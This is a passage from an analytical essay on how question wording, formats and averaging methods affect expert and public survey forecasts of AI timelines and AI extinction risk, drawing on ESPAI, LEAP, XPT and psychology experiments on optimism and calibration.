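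The same problem arises with catastrophe. If the best case is a probability of zero and the worst case is near-certainty, a 5% estimate is much closer to the best case, whether or not it is too low. If respondents take "realistic" to mean the future they expect, their realistic and best-case answers could also match no matter how seriously they take the risk.

Election forecasts can provide better evidence of error because rival candidates cannot both win. If each side's supporters give their own candidate a better than even chance, at least one side is too hopeful. To check most other predictions, researchers would have to wait for the outcomes. They would also need a comparison group whose question left out the word "realistic" to find out whether the word made people less hopeful.

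### A few seconds to think

A realism instruction might also work by making people stop and think, whatever they take "realistic" to mean. Pedersen (2020), in *Fast optimism, slow realism*, reports four experiments by Hallgeir Sjåstad and Roy Baumeister that compared fast and slow answers. The participants, 2,116 people in the United States and Norway, made 9,036 predictions in total. In the first experiment, people who had to answer quickly thought good events more likely and bad events less likely than people who answered slowly.

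The next two experiments asked about health problems such as heart attacks and diabetes, which are more like the disasters in AI surveys. Again, people who answered quickly thought their own risk was lower than people who answered slowly did. A fourth experiment found the same difference, but not when people judged the average person's risk. Sjåstad and Baumeister concluded that a delay of about 15 seconds was enough to reduce optimism, though the slower answers were still too optimistic by their measure.

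The delay changed people's estimates, but no one tracked who later became ill, so the experiments cannot show that the slower estimates were more accurate. It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI catastrophe, which would affect the respondent and everyone else. If a realism instruction raised researchers' risk estimates, some of the increase could come from the extra seconds they spent on the question.

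### Reasons why an answer could be wrong

Procedural instructions give people something more definite to do. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested whether people become less overconfident if they write down the evidence on both sides. In Experiment 1, volunteers answered two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that their answer was correct. They answered the first questions in the usual way, but before answering the rest they had to list every reason they could think of for and against each option.

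When the 68 volunteers in the analysis did not list reasons, they were 72.0% confident on average and got 62.9% of the answers right. When they listed reasons, they were 69.7% confident and got 66.9% right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), improved from 0.246 to 0.209.

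The smaller part of this improvement came from a 2.3-point drop in confidence. The rest came from a 4.0-point rise in the share of correct answers, although that rise was not significant on its own. If the rise was real, listing reasons also helped people choose better answers, which simply telling them to be less confident could not do.

In Experiment 2, Koriat and colleagues tested which kind of reason mattered. People chose an answer, wrote one supporting reason, one contradicting reason or one of each, and then stated their confidence. Calibration was measured by the squared gap between stated probabilities and the share of answers that were right. Supporting reasons made almost no difference. Contradicting reasons improved the score significantly, from 0.015 to 0.009. Writing one of each improved it by the same amount, from 0.012 to 0.006, though this change was not significant. Because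 the two improvements were equal, the experiment does not show that contradicting reasons work better alone than with supporting ones. Average confidence fell by less than one percentage point in both the contradicting-reason group and the group that wrote one of each.

Some people also found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 who had to give contradicting reasons, 11 wrote mostly or only supporting ones, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The improvement was still significant when they were included.

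Koriat and colleagues argue that telling people to work harder has little effect unless the task changes. They cite research on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had seen it coming. Urging people to try harder or warning them about the bias did not reduce it, but having them explain how a different outcome could have happened reduced it greatly. This is some of the best support for using a procedural instruction instead of a realism instruction, although it comes from judgements about the past.

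Listing reasons against their own forecasts would probably lead AI researchers with low estimates of risk to raise them and those with high estimates to lower them. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% would list reasons why one might happen, while a researcher at 80% would list reasons why it might not. An instruction to do this could bring the forecasts closer together while barely changing the average.

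### Lawyers and their own cases

In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues tried a similar technique with professionals forecasting outcomes that mattered to them, rather than with people answering general-knowledge questions. They asked 481 American lawyers to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, state the minimum result they would count as a win, and give the probability of achieving at least that. They randomly assigned some of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving the probability.

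The average estimate was 64.3% in both groups, but the lawyers achieved their goals in 56.8% of cases. In both groups, lawyers who gave estimates above 60% were clearly overconfident. Lawyers with over ten years in practice were no better calibrated than the others.

This null result is more informative than the one from the students' assignments because the groups were larger, with 212 lawyers who listed reasons first and 269 who did not. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in average estimates extends less than 4 percentage points either side of zero. The interval excludes a reduction large enough to close the 7.5-point gap between confidence and success, but a reduction half that size is near the edge of the interval.

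Among lawyers who gave estimates below 45%, the researchers found better calibration in those who had listed reasons first. But the two groups' forecasts were almost identical, averaging 27.8% for lawyers who had listed reasons and 26.4% for those who had not. The difference in calibration therefore came from how often the lawyers succeeded, and was probably chance.

The experiment may have understated the effect of listing reasons. Many lawyers completed a paper questionnaire at a training seminar, where the researchers could not control the order in which they read or answered the questions. Another 18 lawyers in the reasons group refused to give any reason. Both problems would make the two groups more alike.

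Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also suggest that the lawyers were too invested in their cases for such a simple exercise to work. In earlier research, considering the weaknesses of a case did reduce bias, but those participants were judging assigned, simulated cases. An AI researcher may find it easy to list reasons why a rival's prediction could fail and still give the same forecast for their own project.

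### Tying a forecast to past cases

People can also base a forecast on how similar projects turned out. Buehler and colleagues tested this in Study 4, using the computer tutorial that their observers had made predictions about. The 123 students were in three groups. One group made a prediction without special instructions. Before predicting, students in another group recalled how far ahead of their deadlines they had finished similar assignments and were reminded to keep that experience in mind.

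The remaining students had to connect their experience to the new task before making their prediction. They worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described a plausible way, based on past experience, that this could happen.

| Measure | No special instruction | Recalled past work | Tied forecast to past work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days to finish | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
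| Actual days to finish | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average error, ignoring direction | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |

Recalling past tasks did not change the students' predictions, even though they had just reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline. When students connected their past experience to the new task, their predictions were about a day and a half longer and no longer biased on average. But the individual predictions were no closer to the actual times.

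For example, suppose one student finishes four days later than predicted and another finishes exactly on time. Their average bias and average error are both two days. If both add two days to their forecasts, the first is still two days too optimistic and the second is now two days too pessimistic. The average bias is now zero, but the average error is still two days.

Buehler and colleagues found the same pattern in Study 1, with 37 students writing theses. When asked to predict as accurately as possible, the students said they would finish in 33.9 days on average. When they assumed that everything would go as poorly as it could, they said 48.6 days. They took 55.5 days, not counting four who had not finished when the records ended. The pessimistic forecasts were less biased, but they missed by 23.2 days on average, compared with 22.6 for the ordinary forecasts.

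Removing a shared bias could still be useful in a survey. AI surveys usually report the median forecast for a single event. Some differences between respondents cancel out in a median, but an error that most of them share does not. An instruction that moved people by about the right amount could therefore improve the median without making the typical respondent more accurate.

The students' past experience may not have caused the improvement in Study 4, because those who connected it to the new task also wrote a less hopeful scenario. But past experience is the likelier explanation, because writing pessimistic scenarios did not change final predictions in later experiments by Newby-Clark and colleagues. The students did not simply copy their usual pattern, though, or their forecasts would have been far too late.

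Researchers forecasting AI capabilities could compare earlier forecasts with the dates on which systems reached each milestone. If those forecasts underestimated progress, as some did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the comparison might well lead researchers to expect faster progress, whereas a general request to be realistic might lead them to allow for delays. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, so an instruction to consider past cases would have to use looser comparisons, and respondents could reasonably disagree about which ones are relevant.

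### Warnings about a specific bias

When people forget to consider their opponent in a quiz, they are too hopeful about easy categories and too pessimistic about hard ones. In *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism*, Windschitl, Rose and colleagues tested a warning that named this error.

The researchers ran three studies with between 56 and 60 students each. Pairs of students competed in categories from easy to hard, and each student estimated their chance of winning each category. Before estimating their chances, some students estimated both contestants' scores and read a strong warning that people usually neglect their competitor's performance, which it called "a biased form of thinking". The warning also included a procedural instruction to consider both performances before each estimate.

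In Study 1, the correlation between how easy a category was and how likely students thought they were to win fell from 0.71 without the warning to 0.42 with it. In Study 2 it fell from 0.50 to 0.33. In Study 3 it was 0.32 with or without the warning, probably because the contestants had already heard each other describe their strengths and weaknesses.

The warning did not make students significantly better at telling which categories they would win, and it did not significantly improve their Brier scores in any of the studies. In Study 1, the average Brier score was 0.28 without the warning and 0.26 with it. A student who had answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

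Windschitl and colleagues used a model of likelihood judgements to examine how much attention students paid to their opponents:

judged chance of winning = *λ* × *own* / (*own* + *rival*) + (1 − *λ*) × *own* / (*own* + *K*)

*Own* and *rival* are the scores a student expects for the two contestants, and *K* is a general standard, which the researchers set at the student's average expected score across all categories. A *λ* of 1 means the student compares the two contestants fully, and a *λ* of 0 means the student ignores the rival.

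Suppose a student expects both contestants to score 6 in an easy category, and *K* is 4. If *λ* is 1, the student judges the chance of winning to be 50%. In Study 1, *λ* averaged 0.22 without the warning, which gives about 58% in this example, and 0.59 with the warning, which gives about 54%.

However, the most accurate value of *λ* was below 1. The students knew little about their opponents, so it made sense to give less weight to their unreliable guesses about an opponent's score. In Study 1, the value that would have best predicted each student's results averaged 0.34 in the group without the warning and 0.49 in the group with it. Some of the apparent bias was therefore a sensible response to missing information, and a strong enough warning could make people overcorrect.

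A warning about optimism could cause the same problem in an AI survey. A researcher may have good evidence for a hopeful forecast, such as unpublished results showing that a safety method works. If the survey warns everyone to be less optimistic, this researcher can't tell from the warning how much of their optimism to keep.

### Asking for the lowest and highest values first

Some methods for eliciting expert judgement ask for the lowest and highest realistic values before the best estimate. This is meant to make people consider a wider range of evidence before they settle on a number. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 550 people in the United States and Canada. Participants estimated percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones in the head, or the share of people in a survey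 who had recently stroked a cat. One group gave their best estimate first, and the other gave it last.

The best estimates were off by about 21.5 to 22 percentage points on average when people gave them first and by about 20 to 20.5 when they gave them last. Accuracy did not differ significantly in eight of the nine separate tests, but combining the experiments showed a small improvement of 0.285 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.117 to 0.453). Mandel and colleagues doubt that a gain of this size is worth the extra questions when the aim is to improve the best estimate, since other methods have produced larger gains with about as many questions.

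The order did not significantly affect the width of people's ranges or how often the ranges contained the right answer. The researchers adjusted the ranges to represent 80% confidence, so 80% of them should have contained the right answer, but only 62% to 67% did across the experiments.

In both groups, the questions about the lowest, highest and best values all began with "Realistically". People were still overconfident, but every group's questions included the word, so the experiments cannot show whether it made any difference.

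## Question wording and forecasts of AI capabilities

Adding an instruction to be realistic would change a question's wording, and wording easily shifts AI researchers' forecasts of when AI will reach a certain level of ability. Survey designers have tested this since 2016 by randomly giving researchers different versions of such questions.

### How three answers become a date

The best-known forecast from the 2023 ESPAI is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but no question mentioned that year. Each respondent gave three pairs of a time and a probability, which are points on a curve showing the probability that HLMI will have arrived by each future date. For example, a respondent might have put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.

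The survey's analysts filled in the rest of each person's curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard choice for waiting times. It gives the probability that the event has happened after *t* years as

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*) d*x*

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches or compresses it in time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. A computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. For the respondent above, a *k* of 1.5 and a *θ* of 16.9 years fit well, giving 10%, 50% and 88%.

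A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot match every set of three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) shows the fit for a respondent who gave a 90% chance of HLMI within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The curve also has to approach 100%, which misrepresents anyone who thinks HLMI may never arrive. However, when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that passed through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

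The analysts combined the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year when that mean reaches 50%.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts asked for the three points in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one of them. The table shows both versions of the HLMI question, with the median 2023 answers that Adamczewski reports.

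| | Fixed years | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The question supplies | 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 50% and 90% |
| The respondent supplies | The probability of HLMI within each period | The number of years until HLMI is that likely |
| Median answers | 10%, 30% and 50% | 5, 20 and 50 years |

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years when asked for probabilities at fixed years, but a 50% chance when asked for the years at which it would reach fixed probabilities. After curve fitting, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. This is a framing effect, because the two wordings ask for the same quantity and someone with a settled view could answer either from the same curve.

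Wording had the same effect on narrower questions. Respondents who were asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople within 20 years gave a median answer of 50%. Of those who were asked instead when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% said 20 years or sooner.

The effect also appeared in earlier surveys. In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the fixed-probabilities wording made timelines about 43% shorter, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 17% to 61%. The paper reports "57% shorter", which seems to come from misreading a regression. The outcome variable was the natural logarithm of the number of years until a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities wording was −0.570 (standard error 0.195). Since e^(−0.570) is about 0.57, the timelines were about 57% as long with that wording.

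The researchers ask anyone citing the result to add that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of variables they tested. This matters less here than for the other variables, because the effect was already known from the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a coefficient of −0.34 (*p* = 0.044) for the same comparison. That would mean timelines about 29% shorter, although the conversion may not be exact because the variables in the regression were standardised.

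*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed AI researchers and members of the public about when AI with subjective experience might arrive, and found no significant difference between the median dates from the two formats (*p* = 0.882). But the AI researchers' answers about the end of the century still differed in the usual direction. The median researcher gave a 70% chance by 2100 when the question supplied the date, but named 2100 as the date for a 90% chance when it supplied the probability.

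Nobody has established why the two formats produce different forecasts. One possible reason is that asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely assumes there is such a year. A sceptic can easily write "5%" beside each date in the fixed-years version, but has to write "never" or invent a distant year in the fixed-probabilities version. In the survey on subjective experience, respondents to the fixed-probabilities version could not choose "never".

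It is also unclear which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature, so they averaged the two, and later ESPAI rounds have done the same. Early results from the surveys' milestones don't show which is better either, because *Forecasting AI Progress* gives them for both formats together. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four of the milestones would happen by January 2022, but only two did, both earlier than expected. An AI system beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, while the combined forecast didn't reach a 50% chance of this until late 2033.

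Even comparing the formats could mislead, because a format that produces earlier dates would have improved the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of AI progress but worsened its forecasts of carbon capture. To show that a format is more reliable and doesn't just produce earlier dates, researchers would need to test it on technologies that developed more slowly than people expected as well as on those that developed faster.

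### All tasks and all occupations

Another pair of ESPAI questions produced a much larger difference. The HLMI question was about every task. Some respondents instead answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption by employers.

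| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. In the fixed-years version of the 2023 survey, however, the median estimated chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

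The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that some respondents took occupations, but not tasks, to include physical work, or thought about adoption despite the instruction. Physical work could explain why respondents expected surgeons to be automated later than HLMI, but not why they expected the same of AI researchers, who work mostly at computers. In 2016 the median forecast for automating AI researchers was between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where respondents had studied, compared with 45 years for all tasks.

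The questions also led respondents to break the problem down differently. Before giving a date for FAOL, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. In 2023, respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs, possibly because of what AI researchers know about such work or their attachment to it.

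Another possibility is that many researchers have no consistent belief about either milestone and form an answer when they see the question. The 2019 survey provides some support for this. It defined human-level AI as machines outperforming the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is easier than outperforming people at all of them. Yet the combined forecast was 2060, slightly later than the 2058 forecast from 2016, which used the stricter definition and the same method of analysis. Opinions could have changed in the meantime, but respondents may also have paid little attention to the details of the definition.

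These explanations are compatible, and the data can't separate them. But forecasts also differ depending on whether the question fixes the years or the probabilities, so some of the inconsistency doesn't come from the meaning of "task" or "occupation". A realism instruction could increase the inconsistency if it led people to picture particular obstacles, as the list of occupations may have done.

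AI Impacts also took a less direct approach, asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level ability since they joined it. If progress continued at a constant rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24-year forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than to the 93-year forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL). But progress in separate research areas is only a rough guide to when machines will be able to do everything.

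### Assuming that nothing disrupts science

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The answers therefore estimate the chance of HLMI if science continues without such disruption, rather than its overall chance.

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 50% if nothing disrupts science. The same researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of a major disruption, such as a world war, and that HLMI would then have only a 10% chance of arriving in time. The overall chance is

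0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%

On the gamma curve from the earlier example, the same adjustment would move the 50% point from 20 years to about 22.

The clause alone could not explain why FAOL was forecast to come so much later than HLMI. Even if a disruption ruled out automation completely, respondents would have to think a disruption was about 93% likely to lower their estimate from a 30% chance within 20 years to 2%. Hardly anyone is likely to be that pessimistic about the future of science.

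The clause matters more when a survey adds a realism instruction. A realistic forecast should allow for wars, pandemics and other setbacks, but the clause tells respondents to leave them out. Some respondents would follow the clause and answer 50%, while others would allow for setbacks and answer 46%. The instruction would then appear to have corrected the second group's optimism, although they had only stopped assuming that there would be no setbacks.

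### What averaging does to the date

The published date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Suppose three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35%, but the median is 10%. If most researchers think the milestone likely by some later date, a few sceptics can pull the mean for that date below the median.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse. In the fixed-probabilities version of the FAOL question, the median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000. The analysts had recorded "never" as 100 million years, so a few such answers were enough to raise the mean far above the median.

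*Forecasting AI Progress* and Adamczewski used different median-based methods, but both found that the choice between mean and median makes little difference to the year in which the combined HLMI forecast reaches 50%. The choice has more effect on the early and late parts of the curve.

Whether analysts combine HLMI and FAOL matters much more. Adamczewski argues that they are two wordings of the same question and gives them equal weight in a single forecast. The table compares this combined forecast with Adamczewski's reproduction of the original method, which gives a slightly earlier 50% date for FAOL than the published 2116.

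| Question | How analysts combined the answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together | Median of more flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

An advantage of the combined forecast is that readers can't pick whichever date they prefer, which they seem to do when given separate dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the FAOL date.

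But if respondents thought they were answering different questions, 2073 is not a good answer to either. It would also hide a deep disagreement. Many respondents' curves put the probability of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 near zero and many others put it near 100%, so an average near 50% describes few respondents' views.

### Forecasts from 2026

Researchers gave all these ESPAI dates in October 2023 or earlier, and a web search found no published timelines from the 2024 round. The most recent comparable forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026.

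The panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

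The 2050 date is also conditional, but not on the ESPAI's assumption about science. Multiplying the medians (80% of 50%) gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050. That chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

LEAP's 2050 and the ESPAI's 2047 are not comparable enough to show that experts now expect slower progress. LEAP has a different panel, leaves out physical work, and asks when other panellists will agree that AGI exists. These differences could easily hide a large change of opinion in either direction.

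The panel also made a forecast that will be much easier to check. METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the time human experts need. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. An instruction that led these experts to predict slower AI progress would probably have made this forecast less accurate.

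### How large an effect to expect

The log-odds scale makes it easier to compare these wording effects with others. The table compares median answers about the next 20 years with the worked example about disruption and with the effect of wishes on likelihood ratings in the experiment by Windschitl and colleagues.

| Change | Probability before and after | Odds multiplied by | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
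| From fixed probabilities to fixed years, for HLMI | 50% to 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| From HLMI to FAOL, with fixed years | 30% to 2% | 0.05 | −3.0 |
| Allowing for disruption (worked example) | 50% to 46% | 0.85 | −0.16 |
| From a neutral card to an unwanted one | 50.2% to 47.8% | 0.91 | −0.1 |

The difference between the two formats is the fairest comparison for the effect of a realism instruction, because both formats concern the same event, as would questions with and without the instruction. The difference between HLMI and FAOL is a poor comparison because respondents may have understood them as different events.

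A realism instruction could have a noticeable effect without being strong evidence of optimism. If it moved the 50% date for HLMI by five years, that would be less than a third of the 17-year gap between the formats. Removing a bias as small as the one in the card experiment would move a 50% forecast by between two and three percentage points. Wishes may affect researchers more than that, but we would still need further evidence to attribute a shift of 10 or 20 points to the removal of wishful thinking.

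Wording effects distort comparisons over time less, as long as the wording stays the same. Almost all the questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) matched those from 2016 and 2022. Among respondents who answered the fixed-probabilities version, the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved about 12 years closer between 2022 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 8 to 17). If AI Impacts had added a realism instruction to every questionnaire in 2023, nobody could have separated the instruction's effect on that date from the effect of developments between the surveys, such as the release of ChatGPT.

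## Question wording and estimates of AI catastrophe

Wording can distort estimates of catastrophe more than it distorts dates, because most of the estimates are small probabilities. If a new wording lowers an estimate by five percentage points, the odds fall by less than a fifth for a researcher who started at 50%, but by more than five-sixths for one who started at 6%.

### The extinction questions in the ESPAI

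The 2023 ESPAI had four questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction, and each respondent was meant to answer two. One was about the long-run effects of HLMI, and AI Impacts picked the other at random from three questions about extinction. Those three all asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but differed in the cause and the time limit. The table's wordings and averages come from AI Impacts, and its sample sizes and shares come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

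| Cause or condition, and time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI exists; its long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

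Some of these differences are expected because the questions differ. The third question covers only catastrophes within 100 years, so it should get lower answers than the first, and its mean is a little lower.

The answers to the second question are harder to explain. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction; somebody could also use AI to build a weapon. The second probability therefore can't be higher than the first, but its mean answer was higher and its median was twice as high. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in means. Even if everyone had answered either 0% or 100%, which would make chance differences as large as possible, the 3.2-point gap would be 1.7 standard errors, and real answers vary much less than that. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, when about 150 people answered each question.

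Perhaps naming a cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely.

Answers to the fourth question are too low for a similar reason. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. Unless AI is more dangerous without HLMI than with it, this probability should be at least as high as the first, but its mean is 9%. The format may explain the difference. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", so they had to leave some for the good ones. Someone with no idea who split the total evenly would give the worst outcome 20%, but might give 50% if asked only whether AI will cause extinction.

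### Why the median can mislead

The median is usually the headline figure from these questions, but it is a poor measure of how much wording matters. It doubled from 5% on the first question to 10% on the second, although the share of respondents giving at least 10% rose by only four percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. That share was six points lower on the third question than on the first, yet the median was 5% on both.

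This happens because people tend to answer in round numbers. If many choose 5% or 10% and few choose anything in between, the median stays at 5% until more than half of the answers are 10% or higher, then jumps to 10%. For the same reason, the median may not reflect changes over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

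A realism instruction could therefore double the published figure by changing the answers of about one respondent in 25. It could also change the answers of one in ten without changing the figure. Anyone testing such an instruction would need to compare the full distribution of answers.

It is also unclear which event the respondents had in mind. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's main limitations, because "disempowerment" covers outcomes that people survive and some respondents wrote about other kinds of disaster. Reporting the result as a 5% chance of extinction may therefore overstate how likely they think extinction is. Participants in the XPT forecast a narrower event, human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Grace and colleagues report a median of 3% for its AI specialists, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%, and 0.38% for its superforecasters. The specialists' interval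 is too wide to show that the narrower wording made any difference.

A web search in December 2026 found no newer ESPAI risk estimates to compare. AI Impacts had described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon" in October 2025.

### Percentages and odds

A much larger effect appeared in a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023 with the results of the XPT. Bouchard (2025) gives the figures in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. The median was 1 in 15 million among other respondents, who first saw the odds of some rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X".

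The first answer is 750,000 times the second. The difference in log-odds is about −13.6, roughly 16 times as large as the difference between the two formats for HLMI dates. Grace and colleagues say the respondents were college graduates and describe the question as being about existential risk from AI, while Bouchard mentions only extinction. The examples included the chance of being killed by lightning, which the survey put at 1 in 300,000.

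The institute changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The examples could have worked as an anchor. Someone who thinks extinction is less likely than death by lightning has to give a number smaller than 1 in 300,000 once they have seen that figure. The form could also matter on its own. People mostly see percentages when an outcome is in real doubt, as in an election, and long odds when the subject is lotteries. Someone who feels that extinction is "very unlikely" might answer 5% in one format and one in several million in the other.

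Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* debated the two explanations, and one proposed an experiment to distinguish them. One group would see the chances of rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for dying from lightning in a lifetime, and answer with a percentage. The other would see mostly everyday odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five, and answer with odds. The first group should give the tiny estimates if the examples cause the effect, and the second should if the answer format does. Because both could contribute, a better design would have four groups, covering each answer format with and without the rare events.

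Neither median is a good guide to what the public believes. A risk of 1 in 15 million by 2100, if it stayed constant, would mean expecting humanity to last for more than a billion years, and few people can have meant that. It seems more likely that most respondents had a vague sense that extinction was improbable, and that the number they gave depended largely on the questionnaire.

### Whether experts would be affected less

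An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected the XPT's own forecasters less. Most of the experts had already formed views on the risks, so the question had less influence on them, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

One reader replied that this could be true and the effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds reduced the experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000, both groups would be less sensitive to format than the public. But the AI specialists' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. A well-known disagreement between the two groups would disappear, and so would most of the apparent risk.

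AI Impacts doubts that researchers write 5% when they mean something tiny. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they too meant tiny numbers. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers, although they had presumably had more chances to think about small probabilities.

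The first argument addresses rounding, but not people who start from a feeling of "very unlikely" and look for a number to match. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5 matches that feeling quite well. One objection to the last argument is that people who already suspected AI of being dangerous had more reason to think about it.

The argument from the high answers is stronger, but it supports the mean better than the median. If everyone who answered 5% or less to the first extinction question meant one in a million, the median would fall to one in a million, because at least half of the respondents gave such answers. The mean would fall from 16.2% to no lower than about 13%, because most of it comes from people who gave much higher probabilities.

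As of December 2026, we found no published test of whether AI researchers give different estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, wrote in November 2025 that the panel's surveys include experiments on framing and on how the questionnaire collects answers, with results to follow. Without such a test, we can't say whether the difference in researchers' estimates would be negligible or would change the headline figure completely.

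Telling people to give realistic estimates seems unlikely to solve this problem, because it doesn't help them distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance. Examples of rare events do help with this, but they also imply that the answer should be similarly low.

### The LEAP scenarios

The answers in LEAP were hard to interpret. In the first wave, panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but human-run laboratories still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in weeks or days. Panelists then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

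*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) originally presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. It reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, also presented the answers as probabilities and gave 28% for the slow scenario. Bouchard objected on three grounds.

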